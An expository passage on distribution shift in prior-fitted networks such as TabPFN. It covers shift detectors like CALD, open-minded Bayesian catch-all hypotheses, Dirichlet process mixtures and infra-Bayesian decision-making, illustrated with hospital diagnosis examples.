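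The queries can also come from a different distribution than the support set, even if the prior covers each separately. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that PFN training normally draws both from the same process. If a hospital supplies young patients as the support set and then asks for predictions about old ones, the network receives a combination that was rare in its training. The predictive integral still defines a forecast for the old patients, perhaps with suitable uncertainty, but the network may approximate it badly. If the relation between measurements and diagnosis also differs between the groups, even the exact integral is wrong, because it assumes the same θ for both.

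### Larger support sets

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, asked when a PFN's predictions converge as the support set grows. Under technical conditions, the exact Bayesian predictions approach those of the process in the prior that is closest to the true one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, just as the estimate in a misspecified model approaches the pseudo-true parameter. But the theorem applies to the exact predictions, which the network approximates only for support sets of the sizes it trained on. The original TabPFN trained on at most 1,023 cases at a time.

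Nagler therefore treats the finished network as an ordinary predictor and splits its error into a random part, the variance, which comes from the particular sample in the support set, and the bias, which remains after averaging over many samples. If replacing one of n cases changes a prediction by at most L/n^α, the random part is at most of order n^(1/2 − α), so it vanishes as n grows whenever α is above 1/2. Nagler proves that it does vanish for a transformer with one layer. TabPFN is a larger transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism computes weighted averages over the support set, and each case has only a small weight when the set is large.

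Bias is harder to remove. To be right for a wide range of processes, a predictor must eventually rely only on cases close to the query. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10% for laboratory values below 5 and 50% for values above 5, the values are evenly spread, and a predictor averages the outcomes of all patients within 1 unit of the query. For a patient at 5.5, a quarter of this window lies below 5, so the prediction converges to 40% instead of 50%. To remove this error, the window would have to shrink as the data accumulate. Attention gives similar cases more weight, but distant cases keep some influence even with unlimited data, so Nagler expects some bias to remain.

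In a test on 500 simulated datasets, TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, while its bias fell until about 1,000 cases and then levelled off. Two hospitals with very large samples from the same population would therefore get nearly the same wrong answer. When Nagler gave the network only the training cases nearest the query, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 cases, though the variance was slightly higher. The test used a single simulated process and the 2022 version of TabPFN, so the bias of newer versions may level off at a different sample size.

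A network can also do better than its training prior would allow. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on linear regression problems whose coefficient vectors came from a fixed list. With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the network behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior contains only those vectors, and it failed on new ones. With more than about 2,900, small networks learned much as they would from an infinite list, and a large enough variety of vectors let networks solve problems with unlisted ones. To do this, they had to depart from the Bayesian answer for their list, which gives every unlisted vector zero weight. The new problems were still linear regressions, so the result does not show that a network can handle kinds of processes it never trained on.

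### Training on processes that change

Designers can also include some kinds of shift in the prior. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) gives every artificial case a time stamp and lets the causal model that generates the cases change over time. A second random causal model takes the time as input and adjusts a few links in the first. For example, the effect of age on a diagnosis might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three successive years. A network trained on many such drifts can learn to use an effect of about 0.7 in the fourth year. In one artificial test, the ordinary TabPFN tended to keep its old decision boundary even though it received the time as an extra input.

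The gains were much larger on synthetic data than on real data. On eight synthetic datasets, the network's accuracy in later periods was 0.754, compared with 0.665 for the strongest alternative. On ten real datasets, its accuracy was 0.736 compared with 0.712, and the AUROC was almost the same (0.822 compared with 0.820). Its predicted probabilities were also more reliable on both kinds of data. Helli and colleagues attribute the difference in gains partly to the stronger shifts in their synthetic data and partly to the complexity of real shifts.

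The same network did not close the gap between familiar and shifted data on the 14 datasets that Nguyen and colleagues assembled. The average change on shifted data was −1.4 percentage points, and −2.2 points where the shift was harmful. Results were measurably worse on three image datasets, and every harmful shift remained harmful.

These findings are compatible because many of the 14 shifts are not gradual changes over time. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. A prior over gradual drift is little help when the style of the images changes all at once. Helli and colleagues caution that real shifts may have complexities that their prior does not capture.

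### Searching for a model that disagrees

If the prior cannot cover every shift, a monitor can instead check whether the labelled data determine the predictions for a new batch. Suppose that all training patients with a laboratory value below 5 are healthy, all those above 7 are ill, and no patient has a value in between. The model puts its threshold at 6. The monitor searches for another threshold that fits the training labels but changes the model's predictions on the new batch. If the new patients have values between 2 and 4, no such threshold exists. If their values are between 5 and 6, moving the threshold to 5 reverses every prediction in the batch without causing any training errors.

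If the new values are all above 20, however, every threshold that fits the training data gives the same predictions for them, so the monitor raises no alarm. Detectors based on epistemic uncertainty have the same weakness.

Detectron, which Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan published in 2023, trains a small ensemble to disagree in this way and uses the share of the new batch on which the ensemble succeeds to detect a shift. D3M (2025) uses disagreement in a three-stage Bayesian test with guarantees on the rates of false and correct alarms. Both methods alter the weights of a classifier trained for one task, whereas a PFN uses the same weights for every task. Retraining a PFN takes a lot of compute and can make it worse.

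### CALD

Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the Detectron and D3M papers, designed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), a monitor for PFNs. It changes only the decoder, the small last part of the network that turns internal features into class probabilities.

The hospital first sets aside an anchor set of familiar patients with known diagnoses, separate from the support set. CALD then takes a batch of patients without labels and records the PFN's own diagnosis ŷ for each. Next, it adjusts the decoder in 50 small steps to reduce the sum of two losses:

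$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{anchor}}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{batch}}\Big[\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}-\log q(c \mid x, D)\Big],$$

where C is the number of classes. The first loss rewards correct diagnoses in the anchor set. The second rewards moving probability away from the original diagnoses in the batch. CALD notes the anchor loss at the end, λ, and restores the decoder.

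The hospital runs this procedure on K batches of familiar patients and records the λ values for calibration. It then runs the same procedure on each new batch, and CALD raises an alarm if the batch's λ is unusually low. A low λ means the decoder could contradict itself on the batch while still improving on the anchor set. This is difficult with a familiar batch because its patients resemble those in the anchor set, so changing their diagnoses also disturbs the anchor diagnoses.

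This conflict shows up in the gradients of the two losses, g_a for the anchor set and g_e for the batch. A step with learning rate η changes the anchor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - \eta\,\langle g_a, g_e\rangle.$$

Suppose η = 0.001 and ‖g_a‖² = 1. For a familiar batch, the inner product might be −0.8, and the anchor loss would then fall by 0.0002 per step. For a very unfamiliar batch, the inner product might be 0, and the loss would fall by 0.001 per step. If the gradients stayed the same for 50 steps, the loss would fall by a total of 0.01 for the familiar batch and 0.05 for the unfamiliar one.

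The false alarm rate does not depend on this explanation, because CALD ranks each new λ among the calibration values in the same way as a conformal p-value. With K = 50 and a target rate α of 5%, CALD compares the new λ with the third-lowest value in the record, since 0.05 × 51 = 2.55, rounded up. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 3/51, or 5.9%. The general bound is

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

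which gives 7.0% here for a single batch.

### Results on harmful and benign shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL. Half of the 14 datasets were ordinary tables, and the other half were images or texts that another network had turned into tables of features. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. The table shows their average results at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. It also covers the maximum softmax probability (MSP), a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and GradOrth, a detector that uses gradients.

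| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |

With TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time, and the seventh, in a heart disease dataset, 71% of the time. With TabPFN, CALD detected the change of hospital in Camelyon17 only 19% of the time, possibly because TabPFN's decoder is much smaller. With either network, it almost always raised an alarm on two benign shifts, in data on bank marketing and on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients.

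Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off between catching harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones, but the averages give this claim limited support. With TabICL, the MSP caught harmful shifts as often as CALD. CALD's advantage on benign shifts comes entirely from one income dataset, where the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm on that dataset, while the MSP always did. On the other six benign shifts, CALD raised no alarm 50% of the time and the MSP 52%.

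The comparison also favours CALD because Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose its learning rate separately for each dataset and network. The bound on false alarms holds only for settings fixed in advance, so it does not cover these results. They report that a single fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average, with false alarm rates close to the bound.

Some alarms on harmless shifts are hard to avoid. Suppose a model misdiagnoses only some patients over 80. If the share of patients in their twenties doubles and the share in their forties falls by the same amount, accuracy stays the same, but the features of the batch change, which can trigger an alarm. In a simulation where inputs moved harmlessly along the boundary between two classes, CALD mostly did not react to a shift of 0.7 standard deviations but did react to one of 2.1.

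### When the theory applies

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the difference in λ between familiar and unfamiliar batches after T steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{ID}}] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{OOD}}] \ge T\eta\,(\gamma - \epsilon B) - O(T^2\eta^2).$$

Here γ measures how strongly the two losses conflict on familiar batches, ε is a limit on the similarity between the features of anchor patients and unfamiliar patients, and B is a constant. The bound is useful only if ε is below γ/B, which requires a very severe shift. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and the condition failed on all of them.

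They then measured the conflict between the gradients directly and found it stronger for familiar batches on nine of the ten datasets. On the two datasets where this difference was weakest or reversed, λ also barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar batches. This supports their explanation of why CALD works on moderate shifts, but does not guarantee that CALD will work on them.

Even for extreme shifts, the argument that ε becomes small is not conclusive. It uses Nagler's one-layer transformer and assumes that a query unlike any support case spreads its attention evenly, which would give all such queries nearly the same features. But attention weights in that network depend exponentially on a product of the query and the support case. In the simplest version, with support values of 1 and 2, a query x gives the second case e^x times the weight of the first, or 2.7 times at x = 1 and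 about 22,000 times at x = 10. Attention therefore becomes more concentrated as the query moves away, though normalisation inside a real network may limit this effect.

CALD cannot detect a pure concept shift, because it receives no labels for the new batch. It also does not show whether the PFN suited the hospital's data to begin with. If the prior contains nothing like the hospital's patients, the calibration batches are as unlike the network's training data as the new ones are, so λ looks normal. The hospital can check for this by counting the PFN's errors on the anchor set, for which it already has the correct diagnoses.

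## Adding hypotheses that the prior left out

After an alarm, a hospital may know that its model no longer fits, but Bayes' rule has no step for adding a better explanation. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) describes this difficulty in two ways. An ideal Bayesian who has a probability for every possible theory, including those nobody has thought of yet, never has anything new to add, but no real person is in that position. If the Bayesian has probabilities only for the theories people have thought of, those probabilities already sum to one, so a new theory starts at zero and updating cannot raise it.

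### A weight for "none of the above"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed adding a catch-all hypothesis, the statement that none of the listed hypotheses is true. John Earman later described new theories as "shaved off" the catch-all, and in 2016 Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed the idea into a set of rules they call open-minded Bayesianism.

Suppose a doctor in early 2020 is trying to explain a cluster of severe lung infections. She gives influenza a probability of 0.6, bacterial pneumonia 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. A colleague then suggests a new coronavirus, and she gives it half of the catch-all's weight:

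| Hypothesis | Before | After | After, counting only listed hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.632 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.316 |
| New coronavirus | | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Catch-all | 0.10 | 0.05 | |

Influenza remains twice as probable as bacterial pneumonia after the new hypothesis is added, because Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule keeps the probability ratios among the old hypotheses. They regard it as a natural companion to Bayes' rule, which removes the outcomes that did not happen and keeps the ratios among the rest.

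The doctor can now apply the evidence she already has. Suppose the patients tested negative for influenza and did not respond to antibiotics, and that this combination had a probability of 0.001 under influenza, 0.004 under bacterial pneumonia and 0.2 under the coronavirus. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.0006, 0.0012 and 0.01, so the coronavirus has a probability of 85% among the listed hypotheses. Without the coronavirus on the list, the probabilities would have been 67% for bacterial pneumonia and 33% for influenza.

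Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted old evidence to be able to support a new hypothesis in this way. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five are positive. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one, so the results favour a careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test comes out positive. If she gives all three explanations equal prior weights, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and she doesn't need to order more dishes.

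### A hypothesis that makes no forecast

The catch-all itself is harder to test because it makes no definite forecast. In the doctor's case it could mean another virus, a poison or a faulty laboratory, and each would give the test results a different probability. If x stands for the unknown likelihood of the catch-all, the posterior probability of the coronavirus is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.0118 + 0.05x}.$$

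This is 85% if x is 0 and 16% if x is 1. Before the colleague's suggestion, the posterior probability of the catch-all could have been anything from 0 to 98%. Its prior weight of 0.1 is hardly better justified, since the doctor cannot compare a known disease with everything she has not thought of.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's method has several versions. The "vocal" version keeps the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values, while the "silent" version calculates only with the listed hypotheses. In a hybrid, the user follows the silent version until a new hypothesis appears, then takes its prior weight from the catch-all and recalculates everything from the old data, as the doctor did. Romanovskiy argues that a workable catch-all cannot have a definite prior or likelihood, and prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal partly for this reason. He also argues that nobody has shown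 that a rational person must always include a catch-all.

Without these numbers, the doctor can say that the coronavirus is about eight times as probable as bacterial pneumonia, but not how probable it is overall. If she is deciding whether to close a ward, she must either guess the missing numbers or act as though her list were complete.

Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose the doctor's weights of 0.6 and 0.3 came from last month's records, which list 60 cases of influenza and 30 of bacterial pneumonia, all diagnosed from symptoms. If 20 of the 60 influenza patients may have had the coronavirus instead, the ratio should fall from 2:1 to 4:3. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson published a counterexample to the rule in 2021, and Romanovskiy builds on it with two more. He concludes that the rule has exceptions but is still useful as part of a more general procedure.

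### When new hypotheses keep arriving

Earman worried that later theories would get too little weight to have a chance. If the doctor always gives a new hypothesis half of the catch-all's remaining weight, the tenth one starts with a weight of about 0.0001. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) found that the greater danger is giving new hypotheses too much weight.

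If the true hypothesis has any positive prior weight, with probability 1 the Bayesian forecast for the next observation converges to the true probability. This standard guarantee still holds if the user adds only finitely many hypotheses after the true one, because the model is an ordinary Bayesian one from the last addition onwards. It can fail if the user never stops adding them.

The silent version fails most easily because the user can give a new hypothesis any posterior weight. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the user's list already includes the hypothesis that says so. Someone then proposes that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the user gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.2. The forecast for tails is now at least 0.2, although the true probability is 0.1. If such proposals keep coming and the user gives each one the same weight, the forecast never settles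 at 0.1.

Taking the prior weight from a limited catch-all does not solve the problem, because someone who has already seen the data can design a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. Suppose the coin is fair and the tenth new hypothesis, with a prior weight of about 0.0001, gives the tosses so far a likelihood of 1. If the other hypotheses gave each of the last 20 tosses a probability of 1/2, their likelihoods are below one in a million, so the new hypothesis has at least 100 times the posterior weight of all the others combined. If it also gives the next toss a 0.9 probability of heads, the model's forecast jumps to about 0.9. Afterwards the hypothesis can treat the coin as fair, like the others, until another new hypothesis displaces it after a slightly longer wait. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this can continue forever, whatever the coin does, so the forecasts are certain not to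 converge.

This can happen even though the true hypothesis never loses its positive prior weight, because the guarantee assumes that the same set of hypotheses produced all the forecasts. Here, each added hypothesis is weighted by its fit to earlier tosses, which were forecast without it.

### Giving no credit for old data

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the method by removing this credit. They set the likelihood of a new hypothesis on the old data equal to the product of the forecasts that the model actually made:

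$$p(x_1,\dots,x_t \mid H_{\text{new}}) := \prod_{s=1}^{t} p_{s-1}(x_s),$$

where p₍ₛ₋₁₎(xₛ) is the probability that the model gave to observation s just before it arrived. The new hypothesis therefore counts as having predicted the past exactly as well as the model did, and its weight when it joins the list is simply its prior weight. The hypothesis that all the tosses were inevitable would join with a weight of about 0.0001 and barely change the forecast.

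With this rule, the forecasts are the same as if every new hypothesis had been on the list from the start and had made the same forecasts as the model until somebody proposed it. The true hypothesis then keeps a fixed share of the weight behind all the forecasts, which is enough for convergence. The idea comes from online learning theory, where similar methods combine forecasts from experts who sometimes abstain.

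The proof assumes that somebody eventually proposes the true hypothesis and that all the prior weights for new hypotheses come from one limited reserve. The hypotheses and their weights may depend on the data, but the proof treats that dependence as a fixed rule. The result covers only the forecast for the next observation, although Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that forecasts further ahead converge too. They leave open when a user should look for new hypotheses, and suggest combining their method with model checking that reveals a misfit.

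Ignoring old data slows learning when the new hypothesis is a good one. The coronavirus would join the doctor's list with a probability of 5% instead of 85%. A second cluster of patients with the same test results would raise it to 79%, so the doctor would reach nearly the same conclusion one cluster later. The food inspector would have to order more dishes although she already has good reason to suspect her strips. Whether to count the old data depends on how easily people can invent explanations after seeing it. Contaminated strips are a simple explanation that the inspector could have listed beforehand, unlike a hypothesis that specifies the result of every past toss.

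### Priors that leave room for new clusters

Another approach is to include a supply of new hypotheses in the prior from the start. The best-known example is the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each observation belongs to a cluster, and each cluster has its own parameters, drawn from a base distribution. If n observations have arrived, the next one joins an existing cluster k, which has nₖ members, or starts a new one with these prior probabilities:

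$$P(\text{cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, the probability of a new cluster is about 0.1% after 1,000 observations, and it never reaches zero. The expected number of clusters under the prior is about 7.5 after 1,000 observations and 14.4 after a million.

Unlike the catch-all, a new cluster has a likelihood, which can be calculated from the base distribution. Suppose the sensor from the changepoint example has given 1,000 readings around 0, all in one cluster, and the base distribution is the earlier prior for a new segment's mean. A reading of 5 is again about 23,600 times as probable under a new mean as under the old one. The prior odds are 1 to 1,000, so the posterior odds are about 24 to 1 in favour of a new cluster. The model becomes slower to accept a new cluster as ordinary readings accumulate. After 100,000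 of them, the same reading of 5 would leave the odds at about 4 to 1 against.

A Dirichlet process mixture can easily represent readings that split into two groups around −3 and 3, which the changepoint detector handled badly because it allowed only one peak per segment. But the mixture fixes the form of each cluster and leaves only the number of clusters open. If the sensor alternates strictly between −3 and 3, the model finds both groups but still gives each a probability of about one half at the next reading, because it doesn't use the order of the data. If a group has a skewed shape and the model allows only normal clusters, it will use several clusters to describe that group.

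The inferred number of clusters can be misleading even when the model assumes the right form for each cluster. In 2013 Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved this for a mixture of normal clusters with variance 1, applied to data from a single standard normal distribution. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability of exactly one cluster approaches 0 instead of 1.

This happens partly because the prior favours small extra clusters. With α = 1 and 1,000 readings, it gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a single cluster and a combined probability of 1/999 to all the ways of splitting off exactly one reading. With the sensor's base distribution, a reading near the centre is about ten times less probable in a cluster of its own. This penalty does not grow with the amount of data, so more readings never rule out such splits. The extra clusters are usually small and do little harm to the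 forecast, but they make the number of clusters among a hospital's patients an unreliable estimate of the number of diseases. Filippo Ascolani and colleagues later proved that the number of clusters can converge to the right value for some mixtures if α has its own prior and the model learns it from the data.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

All these methods still need a definite forecast from every hypothesis they use. Laplace's rule, the forecast (h + 1)/(n + 2) from the bent-coin example, can repeatedly favour the wrong side. Suppose a sequence consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After the run of 16 heads, there are 21 heads in 31 tosses, so the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. By the end of that run the rule favours tails, but the next 64 tosses are all heads.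 The forecast keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and is on the wrong side for the first third of every long run.

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a way to handle misspecified priors, building on an older field called imprecise probability. Each hypothesis is a convex set C, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. An agent chooses the action a with the best expected utility in the worst case:

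$$\max_a\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[U(a)].$$

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained its purpose to Filan using a stream of bits in which only the even-numbered ones follow a pattern the agent understands. If the agent's prior is wrong about the odd bits, it may fail to learn about the even ones too.

For example, suppose even bits are 1 with probability 0.9 and odd bits with probability 0.05. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but gives each odd bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. Hypothesis B gives 0.5 for the even bits and 0.1 for the odd ones. B gains more on A in the odd bits than it loses in the even ones. If A and B start with equal weights, the odds typically favor B by about 60,000 to 1 after 100 pairs of bits, and the agent forecasts the even bits as if they were fair coin tosses.

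An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9, with no constraint on the odd bits. A bet that wins one unit if an even bit is 1 and loses one unit otherwise has an expected gain of 0.8 under every distribution in the set, so the agent accepts it. For the same bet on an odd bit, the worst case is a certain loss, so the agent declines. As long as the real source is in the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case utility.

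Filan asked what would be lost by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that averaging produces a single distribution, which has guarantees only for sources that match the prior. In this example, averaging could turn the open-ended hypothesis back into A.

Updating a set of distributions after an observation is also harder than updating one distribution. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and then looks for the worst case again, it may abandon a plan it had considered best beforehand. Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule designed to avoid this. Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form, and described the combination with reinforcement learning as a further contribution.

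In the sequence with doubling runs, caution avoids losses under some betting arrangements and forgoes winnings under others. If an opponent offers even odds only on the first toss of each run, someone who follows Laplace's rule and bets on the more probable side loses every time, whereas an agent whose set contains every possible sequence declines to bet and loses nothing. But if bets are available on every toss, the follower of Laplace's rule wins about two thirds of them in the long run, and the cautious agent still earns nothing. A third person who notices that the runs double in length could win nearly every bet. The cautious agent is protected from losses due to lacking that hypothesis, but its set does not supply the hypothesis.

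The benefit therefore depends on how the user chooses the sets. If a set allows every sequence, the agent has no basis for choosing an action, but a narrow set may leave out the real source. An infra-Bayesian agent can put a prior over several sets, so it does not have to assume the worst about everything, but that prior is fixed too. The guarantee still requires one of the sets to contain the real source, although this is easier when the sets are large. Critics also doubt that a theory of idealised agents will explain much about learning systems that people can build.

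### What to do after an alarm

In practice, a hospital that receives an alarm can stop using some predictions, restart the model on recent data, enlarge the model or collect correct diagnoses. These responses require different knowledge:

| Response | What the hospital needs to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Which predictions to distrust, and who can decide instead | More work for staff |
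| Restart | When the change happened, and that the old model family still applies | Loss of useful older data |
| Enlarge the model | An alternative definite enough to make forecasts | Risk of fitting past data too closely |
| Ask for labels | Which cases to check, and how to find the right answer | Delay and expense |

Abstaining requires the least knowledge of what has changed. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as referring a patient to a specialist, the hospital should refer anyone whose diagnosis has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But after a paradigm shift, the model's probabilities are poor estimates of that chance. The hospital may have to stop using the model for a whole group of patients until it has checked some diagnoses.

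The hospital can use labels to estimate how serious the problem is. If doctors check 100 randomly chosen patients and find 30 wrong diagnoses, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 21% to 39%. The corrected cases can also help the hospital choose between restarting and enlarging the model. If the old model family fits the recent labelled cases after retraining, restarting is probably enough, as it might be after the change in the definition of sepsis. If the retrained model still fails its checks, the hospital has reason to look for a new hypothesis.

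Restarting would not have solved the problem in early 2020, because the recent records still used the old diagnoses. A hospital could have referred the unusual patients to specialists straight away, but it could not have added COVID-19 to its classifier until doctors had identified the disease and could label some cases. Sometimes the model needs no change, as with the two hospitals whose monitors gave different readings.
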